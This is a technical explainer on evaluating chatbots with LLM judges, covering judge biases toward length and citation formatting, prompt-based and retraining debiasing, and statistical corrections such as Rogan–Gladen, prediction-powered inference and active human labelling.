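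Xu and colleagues propose a test for deciding whether to apply the correction. The evaluator obtains trusted verdicts on a few pairs, called anchors, from people or a strong judge, and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With 40 anchors, the test switched the correction on in 59% of the cases where it would have helped and never where length reflected real quality. The test was run 6,000 times, but on only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of harmful corrections could be as high as 6%. The test is also so cautious that much of the gain is lost. Using it found 76% of the top answers, compared with 85% when the correction was always on. If the anchors come from a strong judge, that judge may share the preference being examined, which would make the correction look unnecessary.

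The other solution is to show the judge the same content at two lengths. Quality cancels within each pair, so the verdict depends only on c and κ, and the comparisons can measure c. Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual pairs of this kind. People need to judge the pairs too if the aim is to remove only the part of the judge's length preference that exceeds their own.

Word count may be the wrong feature to adjust for. GPT-4o mini chose the elaborated answer in every pair with the same content, but it marked down answers padded with obvious filler. It was rewarding the appearance of substance, while a regression on length treats elaboration and filler alike.

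### Retraining the judge

A developer who controls the judge can try to train the preference out of it. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with their four reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the models on these pairs, with the original winner still labeled as better. They also mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

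After retraining, the average gap between how often models and people favoured each of the five features fell by half, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. But miscalibration, the share of pairs on which models and people disagreed, fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Some of the remaining disagreement was due to rater noise.

Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, but the new examples penalised both anyway. Training pairs that always count against a feature can't teach a model how much of it people like. The pairs may also teach little about length, because the padded answer was already worse and a model could reject it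 for other reasons.

### Telling the judge to ignore presentation

Most evaluators can't retrain their judge, but they can rewrite its prompt. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested what else changes when they do. They studied displays that look like citations, such as source titles and evidence blocks, and gave judges five increasingly strict prompts:

1. Choose the better answer, or a tie.
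2. Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited.
3. Ignore citation formatting, length and polish unless they affect correctness or necessary information.
4. Judge correctness first, then use the completeness of the support or reasoning to break ties, but not presentation.
5. Declare a tie if both answers reach the same correct conclusion, even if their support differs.

On 200 pairs with identical content, the plain prompt produced a clear bias. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Under a strict prompt, all three correctly declared a tie every time. An evaluator who tested only such pairs would conclude that the strict prompt worked perfectly.

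Zhao and colleagues also built 100 pairs of correct answers. In each pair, only one answer had citations, and that answer left out or weakened a necessary step in its support. Two people who didn't know which answer was supposed to be better both preferred the complete one in 91 pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the complete answer, with every pair shown in both orders. The last column is for a two-step procedure described below.

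| Judge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% | 96.5% |

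Almost all the missing verdicts were ties. The collapse under the fifth prompt is unsurprising because that prompt asks for a tie on exactly these pairs. The results under the fourth prompt are more worrying. That prompt explicitly lets the judge prefer better support, yet Claude missed more than a quarter of the differences and Gemma more than half. On a second set of 50 pairs, about financial calculations, DeepSeek chose the better answer only 46% of the time under the fourth prompt. The judges still told right answers from wrong ones with at least 93% accuracy in the reported tests, so a check on clear errors would not have revealed the problem.

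Extra ties make systems look more alike. If one system were better in all of these pairs and a tie counted as half a win, Claude would give it a win rate of 100% with the first prompt, 86% with the fourth and 55.5% with the fifth. A low Youden's J has a similar effect.

A tie is sometimes the right verdict. In another 100 pairs, the answers were so close that annotators nearly always called them equal, yet under the first prompt GPT-5.5 chose the slightly weaker answer, which had citations, 50.5% of the time. The second prompt cut this rate to zero for all three commercial judges and lowered their scores by at most 3 points on the pairs with a real difference. This evidence favors a mild warning over a strict rule, though Zhao and colleagues don't report how the warning performs on the pairs with identical content.

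The two-step procedure avoids most of the loss. The judge first converts both answers into records with fixed fields, such as the final answer, the supporting facts and any missing support, and leaves out everything that looks like a citation. It then compares the records. This costs five to six times as much as a single call. The procedure's success is also partly due to its design, because the judge is already evaluating the answers when it lists missing support.

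Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, report more encouraging results from prompts alone. They warned three judges about a specific bias, or had each judge criticise its first verdict and then reconsider. The warning helped most against invented citations, where it raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma 4 26B's from 51.0% to 74.8%. It slightly lowered accuracy on formatting for all three judges and changed accuracy on length by only about one point in either direction. The small effect on length fits Hou and colleagues' finding that judges rarely changed their verdicts when told to ignore length. Self-criticism worked better than the warning on both length and formatting, and it raised Gemma's accuracy on the length test from 76.4% to 91.6%.

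These tests couldn't have detected the loss that Zhao and colleagues found. The tests on citations and formatting paired a right answer with a wrong one, and the citations or formatting were always added to the wrong one. A judge that marked down every answer with these additions would have scored well, and no item compared two correct answers of different quality.

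## Correcting a judged score with human labels

Human labels on a slice of the answers can correct a judge's pass rate even when the cause of the judge's bias is unknown. If the judge's pass rate on that slice is six points higher than people's, it is probably about six points too high on the other answers too, whether the cause is length, markdown, self-preference or general leniency. The evaluator subtracts this difference from the judge's overall pass rate, which corrects the average but doesn't fix any wrong individual verdicts.

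The calculations below assume that the human labels are correct and that the labeled slice is a random sample of the answers under evaluation. Either assumption can fail, because raters disagree and evaluators often reuse labels from an older system.

Suppose the judge accepts 1,320 of the chatbot's 2,000 answers, or 66%. People label a random sample of 200, with the same results as in the earlier agreement table. They accept 60% of the sample, and the judge accepts 66% of both the sample and the other 1,800 answers.

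### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let s be the judge's sensitivity, c its specificity and t the share of all answers that people would accept. The judge's expected pass rate is the sum of its right and wrong acceptances:

p = s × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t) = (1 − c) + J × t

where J = s + c − 1 is Youden's J. For this judge, s is 0.9 and c is 0.7, so p is 0.3 + 0.6t, as before. Solving for t gives

t = (p + c − 1) / J

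or (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 60%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It fails when J is zero, and sampling error can push it to impossible values. If this judge passed only 25% of the answers, the formula would give −8%, which an evaluator would have to report as zero.

The corrected rate inherits the sampling error of all three estimates that go into it. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues give its approximate variance as

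[ p(1 − p)/N + t² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/n₀ ] / J²

N is the number of answers that only the judge has graded (1,800), and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers in the slice that people accepted (120) and rejected (80). The three terms in the brackets are 0.00012, 0.00027 and 0.00042. Specificity contributes the most because its estimate rests on only 80 answers. Dividing the sum by J² (0.36) nearly triples it. The standard error is 4.8 points, and the 95% interval is 60% ± 9.3. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts, a standard adjustment for small samples, which widens the interval to about ± 9.5.

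The division by J² arises because the correction stretches out the differences that the judge compressed, and it stretches the noise along with them. Suppose the judge's sensitivity were 0.75 and its specificity 0.55, so that J is 0.3. The judge would pass 63% of the answers, only three points above the true rate. The corrected estimate would have a standard error of 11.5 points, so it would usually be much further from the truth than the raw score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* traces this warning to a 2003 paper by Greiner on medical tests, which found that the correction can increase the total error.

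### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any machine-learning predictions that accompany a small set of trusted measurements, with examples from protein research, astronomy and ecology. For an average, it subtracts the judge's bias on the slice from the judge's rate on the other answers:

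estimate = judge's rate on the others − (judge's rate on the slice − human rate on the slice)

Rearranged, this is the human rate on the slice, plus the judge's rate on the others, minus the judge's rate on the slice. In the example, that gives 60 + 66 − 66 = 60%. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

The interval combines the uncertainty in the estimated bias with the uncertainty in the judge's rate. On each answer in the slice, the judge's verdict minus the human verdict is +1 (24 answers), −1 (12 answers) or 0 (164 answers). These differences average 0.06 and have a variance of 0.1764, so the estimated bias is 6.0 ± 5.8 points. The judge's rate on the other 1,800 answers is uncertain by ± 2.2 points. The two errors are independent, so the square of the combined margin is the sum of their squares. This gives a corrected rate of 60% ± 6.2 points, with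 nearly all of the uncertainty coming from the slice.

PPI requires no assumptions about how the judge produces its verdicts. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions reduce precision but do not make the interval invalid. However, according to the same paper, the interval will be too narrow if the predictor has learned from the labels used for the correction. An evaluator who tunes the judge's prompt on the 200 labels therefore needs new labels to correct the judge's score.

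Poor predictions can cost so much precision that the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 66% of answers at random, whatever their quality. PPI would still be right on average, but its interval would be ± 9.7, compared with ± 6.8 for the 200 human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the judge's contribution a weight, λ:

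estimate = human rate on the slice + λ × (judge's rate on the others − judge's rate on the slice)

With λ = 0 this is the human labels alone, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. The slice is random, so the difference in brackets averages out to zero over repeated samples, and any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate. The choice affects only the variance, which for a slice of n answers is

t(1 − t)/n − 2λ × J × t(1 − t)/n + λ² × p(1 − p) × (1/N + 1/n)

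The middle term is the benefit of using the judge: when the slice happens to contain unusually good answers, an informative judge notices and the correction pulls the estimate back. The last term is the noise that the judge adds. The sum is smallest when

λ = N/(N + n) × J × t(1 − t) / (p(1 − p))

The weight is proportional to J, so a useless judge gets a weight of zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. In the example, the first factor is 1,800/2,000, or 0.9, and the product of the remaining factors is 0.6 × 0.24/0.2244, or 0.64.

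The agreement table also gives the 0.64. People accept 82% of the answers that the judge accepts (108 of 132) and 18% of those that it rejects (12 of 68), a difference of 64 points. If the judge's pass rate is one point higher in the full set than in the slice, the human rate is probably about 0.64 points higher. The factor of 0.9 appears because the slice is a tenth of the full set. Comparing the slice with all 2,000 answers instead of the other 1,800 removes the need for that factor and gives the same estimate.

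With a weight of 0.58, the PPI++ interval is 60% ± 5.5 points. In practice the evaluator also has to estimate the weight from the slice, which adds a small error that shrinks as the number of labels grows.

### The same 200 labels, used in different ways

| Method | Weight on the judge's difference | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | – | 66% ± 2.1 | 63.9% to 68.1% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 60% ± 9.3 | 50.7% to 69.3% |
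| Human labels alone | 0 | 60% ± 6.8 | 53.2% to 66.8% |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 60% ± 6.2 | 53.8% to 66.2% |
| PPI++ | 0.58 | 60% ± 5.5 | 54.5% to 65.5% |

The raw judge's interval is by far the narrowest, but it is centred on the wrong value and excludes the human rate. Rogan–Gladen does worse than the human labels alone, even though it uses the same labels plus 1,800 extra verdicts.

With a random slice, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives exactly the same answer as PPI++ with the weight λ set to 1/J. Applied to the slice alone, the formula returns the human rate of 60%. It then divides any difference between the judge's rate on the slice and its rate on the other answers by J, which here means multiplying the difference by 1.67.

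Suppose the judge had passed 68% of the other 1,800 answers instead of 66%. Human labels alone would still give 60%. With the same weights as before, PPI++ would give 61.2%, plain PPI 62% and Rogan–Gladen 63.3%. A two-point gap between the 200 labelled answers and the rest could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is 3.5 points. Rogan–Gladen enlarges the whole gap, on the assumption that it is a real difference in quality that the judge has understated.

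The variance is a parabola in λ with its minimum at λ = 0.58, so any weight between 0 and about 1.16, twice that value, gives a lower variance than the human labels alone. Plain PPI's weight is inside that range, but Rogan–Gladen's is outside it. When the judge has graded a very large number of answers, Rogan–Gladen has a lower variance than the human labels alone only if the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's exceeds one half, and here it is 0.385. Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. Both must exceed about 85% even in the best case, where people accept half of the answers.

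Rogan–Gladen gives a wider interval, but it can work when the slice is not a random sample. Suppose the evaluator builds the slice from 100 answers that people accepted and 100 that they rejected, to get a better estimate of specificity. The human rate on this slice is 50% by design, and the judge passes 60% of it. If the judge passes 66% of the other answers, plain PPI gives 50 + 66 − 60 = 56%, which is four points too low, and PPI++ gives about 53%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 60%, because it uses the slice only to estimate sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on how many good answers the slice contains.

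Lee and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation. They kept the true pass rate of the evaluated answers at 50% and varied the labelled answers' pass rate from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed. The simulation gave the judge the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets, but a real judge's may differ between them. If the answers that humans rejected in the labelled slice are unusually easy for the judge to reject, the estimated specificity will be too high and the correction will be wrong. This matters most when an evaluator reuses the correction for another chatbot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes such reuse as possible in principle for Rogan–Gladen but not generally for PPI++.

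### Tests on simulated and real verdicts

Lee and colleagues tested their intervals on a simulated judge with the same sensitivity and specificity as the one in the example. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true pass rates between 0% and 100%. Each simulation had 1,000 judged answers and a separate set of 200 labelled ones, split evenly between accepted and rejected. The raw judge's 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates near the one where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out. The Rogan–Gladen interval contained it about 95% of the time at every rate.

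They also estimated the win rates of six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, against random opponents on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 mini was the judge, and they treated the site's human votes as the truth. In each of 100 repetitions, they used a random tenth of the votes for calibration and hid the rest. The correction removed most of the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But those intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so they would often fail to separate two similar models.

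Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large random samples, plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, in which case the two are equal. The best weight is never more than 1, because it is a difference between two acceptance rates multiplied by a fraction, and 1/J is never less than 1. Plain PPI's weight of 1 is therefore always at least as close to the bottom of the variance parabola as Rogan–Gladen's 1/J. Chen and colleagues also showed that for pass-or-fail verdicts, no other standard estimator that uses the same information improves on PPI++ with the best weight, at least in large samples.

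Their simulations used 2,000 items, of which people had labelled 20, 100 or 200 on average. The judge's sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, and each combination ran 1,000 times. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, which makes J only 0.2, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. With 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased, because the estimated J can be very small by chance when there are so few labels.

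To test on real votes, Chen and colleagues took between 414 and 494 Arena comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The judges were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. They used a random 10% of the human votes as the slice and repeated the split 1,000 times, with 90% intervals.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | How often it contained the human win rate |
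|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | – | From 0% to nearly 100% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points | 100% |
| Plain PPI | 35 to 44 points | Slightly above 90% |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points | Close to 90% |

The raw interval never contained the human win rate for either judge on the Qwen pairing, or for GPT-4o mini on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Rogan–Gladen interval always contained it, but gives almost no information when it covers most of the range from 0% to 100%.

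PPI++ was clearly the best of the corrections, but the judges' verdicts seem to have helped little. Each slice held only about 41 to 49 votes, which by the usual formula would give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide without any judge. The estimated J was between 0.14 and 0.46, low enough that the judge's verdicts could hardly improve the PPI++ estimates. The PPI++ intervals were slightly wider than those the formula gives for the votes alone, perhaps because the weight and the variance had to be estimated from so few votes.

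### Scores on a scale

PPI and PPI++ work for numerical scores with the same formula. Suppose people give the answers in the slice an average of 3.4 out of 5, and the judge's averages are 4.0 for those answers and 4.1 for the rest. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is 3.4 + 0.5 × (4.1 − 4.0) = 3.45. The best weight is now the slope from a regression of human scores on the judge's scores, multiplied by the same N/(N + n) as before. The two scales don't need to match, because the slope converts one into the other. Rogan–Gladen is harder to extend because, with several categories, it needs a full table of how often the judge gives each of its grades to answers with each human grade, and every entry needs labels.

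A single slope wastes information when the relationship between judge and human scores is curved. For example, people might rate answers the judge scores 2 and 3 almost the same, but rate those it scores 4 and 5 very differently. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that gave scores of 1, 2 or 3 to answers whose true quality averaged 1, 2 and a third value, which they varied from 3 to 9. The corrected intervals all remained valid. When the third value was above 3, the narrowest intervals came from replacing each judge score with the average human score for answers that received it, then correcting the result with the human-labeled slice. PPI++ gave the next narrowest, followed by plain PPI. Replacing scores with averages requires enough human labels at every judge score, so a straight line may be safer for a small slice.

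Many researchers use a significance test to decide whether one system scores higher than another. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) adapted nine common tests to use PPI and released them in a software package called evalstats. Some of these tests, such as the Mann–Whitney test, compare the ranks of scores. PPI corrects averages over separate items, but an item's rank depends on every other item. Arawjo therefore restated the Mann–Whitney test as a test of the probability that a random answer from one system outscores a random answer from the other, which PPI can correct.

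Arawjo's simulations also show why close agreement with people is a poor reason to skip the correction. For ratings on a five-point scale, tests on raw judge scores produced the most false positives when agreement between judge and human was between 0.80 and 0.90 on measures such as weighted kappa, a range that researchers often call almost perfect. The false positive rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because noise in a judge's scores hides its biases, while in a precise judge even a slight preference for one system's style produces a significant result. In the simulations with random slices, the corrected tests kept false positives close to the intended rate.

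The weight in PPI++ is unreliable with very small slices, because a handful of labels can give a slope that is far too high or too low. Arawjo moves the estimated weight towards a more stable value, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the estimate is. Even so, evalstats reports no corrected results for fewer than 15 human labels, and its main function also requires at least 50 judged items.

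### Ranking metrics

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applies PPI++ to any metric that averages over items. It uses the resulting intervals to rank models, and counts two models as tied when their intervals overlap. The method also accepts a probability from the judge in place of a firm verdict, so a judgment made with 55% confidence counts for less than one made with 95%.

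Search engines are harder to evaluate this way because people label individual results, while the metric describes a whole list. Precision@4, for example, is the share of the first four results that are relevant to the query. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) has the judge give each of the four results a probability of being relevant. The method then calculates the probability of each of the 16 possible patterns of relevant and irrelevant results, and averages the metric over the patterns using those probabilities as weights. For Precision@4 this is the same as averaging the four probabilities, but the method also works for metrics that depend on which results are relevant, not just how many. Each query then has one human value or one judged value, and PPI++ proceeds as usual.

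On a public set of shopping searches, estimating Precision@4 from 30 human-labelled queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 more queries reduced it to 3.50. Reaching 3.50 with human labels alone would take about 48 queries. Claude 3 Haiku reduced the standard error to 3.86 at a twelfth of Sonnet's cost. Using 3,000 verdicts instead of 60,000 gave nearly the same standard error, because by then almost all the uncertainty came from the 30 labelled queries.

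Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a commercial search system from 100 human labels and 8,400 judged queries. A live experiment with customers confirmed the order. The raw judge scores could not separate the versions. Divekar attributes this to an upward bias that inflated all three scores similarly, but an equal increase would cancel out in a comparison. It seems more likely that the judge also compressed the differences between the versions, as any judge with a low J does.

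### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

PPI++ estimates the judge's errors only from the human-labeled slice. An evaluator who has used the same judge before may know more about those errors. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the judge's two error rates lie within known ranges, taken from earlier calibrations or related tasks. Within those ranges, the method finds the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. Without the ranges, it is about as precise as PPI++.

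If the evaluator in the running example knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, Shen and colleagues' formula would give an interval of about ± 3.2 instead of ± 5.5. But an evaluator who fixed the specificity at 0.8 when it was really 0.7 would get an estimate of about 65%, nearly as far off as the judge's uncorrected score. More verdicts from the judge wouldn't help, because they would only increase the influence of the wrong assumption.

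Ranges reduce this trade-off. In simulations with 50 labels and 10,000 judged items, the method had a lower error than PPI++ as long as the ranges contained the true values. When narrow ranges were centred far from the truth, its error equalled or exceeded that of PPI++. Widening them removed much of the added error but made the estimates somewhat less precise. The theory also shows that for a system that rarely fails, it is most important to have the right range for how often the judge rejects good answers, since nearly all of the answers are good.

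In a revised version, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen and colleagues take the ranges from the human-labeled slice, which removes the need for outside knowledge. The gain is then much smaller. On a set of toxic comments, the mean squared error was at most about 9% lower than with PPI++. Ranges that come from the same 200 labels add little information beyond the labels themselves.

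## How many human labels are needed, and on which items

The number of human labels that a judge saves depends on how closely its verdicts follow people's. Let ρ be the correlation between the two. If the judge has graded an unlimited number of answers, PPI++ makes each human label worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. ρ² is the share of the variation in human verdicts that the judge's verdicts account for. Unlimited judging removes the sampling error in that share, and only the human labels can reduce the rest.

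In the running example ρ² is 0.385, so 200 labels are equivalent to 200/(1 − 0.385), or about 325. With only 2,000 judged answers, ρ² has to be multiplied by the unlabelled share of the answers, here 0.9, which lowers the equivalent to about 306. Without that adjustment, a ρ² of 0.2 is equivalent to having 25% more labels, 0.5 to twice as many and 0.9 to ten times as many.

A judge can agree with people often and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose people accept 90% of a chatbot's answers and a judge accepts 90% at random. The two agree 82% of the time, as in the running example, and the judge's pass rate has no bias. But the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and people's is zero, so using the judge doesn't save any human labels.

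### A limit for judges no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge cannot cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if its verdicts are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers. The theorem assumes that the judge is correct at least half the time, every answer is either right or wrong, people label a random sample, and the judge can mark any number of answers. Comparing the judge's accuracy with the model's makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. On a multiple-choice test without an answer key, for example, the judge has to answer each question itself and check whether the model chose the same option.

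To prove this, Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method can beat PPI++ in this setting. The saving therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ²). They then search every permitted combination of the model's true score and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and find that ρ² never exceeds one half.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge is right about 900 of the answers. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, and there are also 100 wrong answers. If every mistake is accepting a wrong answer, the judge accepts everything and its verdicts carry no information. In the best case, it rejects all 100 wrong answers, along with 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then false, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels. If the model improves and the judge remains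 equally accurate, this best-case value gets closer to 2 but never reaches it.

In the running example, the judge is right on 82% of answers and people accept only 60% of them, so the limit doesn't apply. It does apply if the same judge grades the better chatbot from earlier, whose answers people accept 95% of the time. ρ² then falls to 0.15, and 200 human labels combined with the judge's labels give an estimate as precise as about 236 human labels alone.

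Dorner and colleagues checked the limit by calculating ρ² on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the best possible factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. When GPT-4 judged six chatbots on MT-Bench, the factor came close to two in some cases. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. Using the judge's probabilities instead of firm verdicts raised the factor a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, but not for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5.

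The limit can be much lower than two. If each question has two options, and the model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus others, the factor is at most 1.125. This is because the judge is wrong on every question where their answers differ.

Earlier results are consistent with this. Boyeau and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts to help estimate how often GPT-3.5 Turbo beat other chatbots, which raised the effective number of human labels by up to 50%. By the formula above, a 50% gain corresponds to a ρ² of about one third. The gain was only 20% to 25% for the Bradley–Terry strengths of all six chatbots in the data. These savings are useful, but a project that needed 1,000 human labels would still need several hundred.

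### Ways past the limit

A judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the model can save many more human labels. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the saving from PPI++ rises from a factor of 2 to 2/ε. A tenfold saving therefore requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes. A stronger judge may achieve this, but an evaluator testing the best available model doesn't have one. Stronger judges are more useful for testing the smaller, cheaper models that many applications run on.

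A reference answer can also make the judge's task easier than the model's. The judge only has to decide whether a response matches the reference, so it can be nearly always right about questions it couldn't answer itself. The same applies to tasks that are easier to check than to do, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. A developer with plenty of old labels can also train a specialised judge.

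### Why the slice should be random

Labelling only the answers that look suspicious can make the corrected score worse than the raw one. Suppose half of the chatbot's 2,000 answers are long. The judge passes 80% of the long answers and people pass 64%. The judge passes 52% of the short answers and people pass 56%. Overall, the judge still passes 66% and people 60%.

An evaluator suspects that the judge misgrades long answers, so they label 200 of them and find that the judge is 16 points too generous. The judge passes 64.4% of the other 1,800 answers, so plain PPI gives 64.4 − 16 = 48.4%. That is 11.6 points too low, while the raw score was only 6 points too high. Labelling more long answers would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct this error.

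The evaluator can avoid this by labelling 100 long and 100 short answers, which is called stratified sampling. The judge is 16 points too generous on long answers and 4 points too strict on short ones, which averages to the correct overall bias of 6 points. The groups don't need equal numbers of labels, as long as the evaluator weights each group by its share of all 2,000 answers. Here stratification lowers the variance of the estimated bias by only about 6%, because most of the variation in the judge's errors is within each group. Its main benefit is that it guarantees the slice includes every group.

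Stratifying by the judge's own verdict adds almost nothing to PPI++, which already adjusts for the mix of accepted and rejected answers in the slice. Other groupings could in principle exceed the limit of two, because a judge that is weaker overall than the model it judges may be stronger on some subjects. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the factor was below two in every subject. When those models judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in six subjects for Claude and in one for Llama.

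### Labelling doubtful answers more often

An evaluator can concentrate on doubtful answers without biasing the result if every answer has a known chance of receiving a label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, start with the judge's score for each answer. If a person labels the answer, they add

(human score − judge's score) / π

where π is the chance that this answer had of being labelled. The estimate is the average over all answers. An error on an answer with a 5% chance counts 20 times, because it stands for about 20 such answers, and an error on one with a 50% chance counts twice.

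The best chance of choosing an answer for human labelling is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, with the most doubtful answers always labelled. Suppose the judge is wrong on 2% of the easier half of the answers and 34% of the harder half, which averages to the 18% in the running example. Hard answers should then be about four times as likely to be labelled as easy ones. For the same number of labels, this cuts the variance of the correction by about 27%, which is equivalent to having 37% more labels. Very small chances are risky because a judge error found on an answer with a 1% chance of being labelled is counted 100 times and can move the whole estimate.

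This works only if the evaluator can tell where the judge is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the judge's own uncertainty for this. In one test, they estimated GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash supplied the expensive labels, and the judge was a small model trained to predict them. Active sampling reached a typical error of five points with about 40% of the budget that the expensive labels alone would have needed. Because those labels came from a model, the result provides little evidence about savings on human labels.

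Most of the gain on the full set of questions came from combining the two kinds of label. Active sampling was little better than random sampling, both on those questions and on a question-answering task with real human labels, because the judge's stated uncertainty varied too little. It helped more when the researchers kept only the questions on which the judge was most and least certain. It would have helped even more if they had known the judge's actual errors, so better estimates of uncertainty could make the method more useful.

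The same idea works for comparisons between many systems. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives the best probability of labelling each pair when some pairs cost more to label than others. Its method can use a judge's predicted probabilities to set these labelling probabilities.

### Balancing accepted and rejected answers

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the evaluator another choice, because it needs only the judge's error rates on answers that people accept and reject. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes starting with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind, then using the estimated error rates to decide how many more of each to label. The best ratio of accepted to rejected answers is

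t√(s(1 − s)) : (1 − t)√(c(1 − c))

where t is the human pass rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. In the running example this is almost exactly one to one. Labelling 100 of each kind instead of 120 and 80 would narrow the interval only from ± 9.3 to ± 9.2 points, still much wider than the ± 5.5 from PPI++ with a random slice.

An even split between accepted and rejected answers isn't always best. For the chatbot that people accept 95% of the time, the best split of 200 labels is about 185 accepted answers and 15 rejected ones. Using 100 of each would raise the variance from the estimated error rates by about 70% compared with a random slice. Balancing is also hard in practice because nobody knows which answers people will reject until they label them. It is easiest with answers that already have labels, or when people can keep labelling until they have enough rejected answers.

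### Dividing a budget between judge and people

Judge verdicts are cheap but not free, so a fixed budget has a best division. For random labelling, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best share of answers to label is

√( (judge's cost / human cost) × E / (V − E) )

where V is the variance of the human scores and E is the judge's mean squared error. If E is nearly as large as V or larger, people should label everything.

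The evaluator should first put the judge's scores on the right scale. In the running example, people accept 82% of the answers that the judge accepts and 18% of those that it rejects. Replacing its verdicts with 0.82 and 0.18 reduces E from 0.18 to 0.148, while V is 0.24. If a human label costs $1 and a verdict costs one cent, the evaluator should label about 12.6% of the answers. A budget of $200 then pays for about 1,470 verdicts and 185 labels, which together give the same precision as 279 human labels. If a verdict costs ten cents, the best split of the budget gives the precision of only 208 labels. The judge is then hardly worth using, because $200 buys 200 labels without it.

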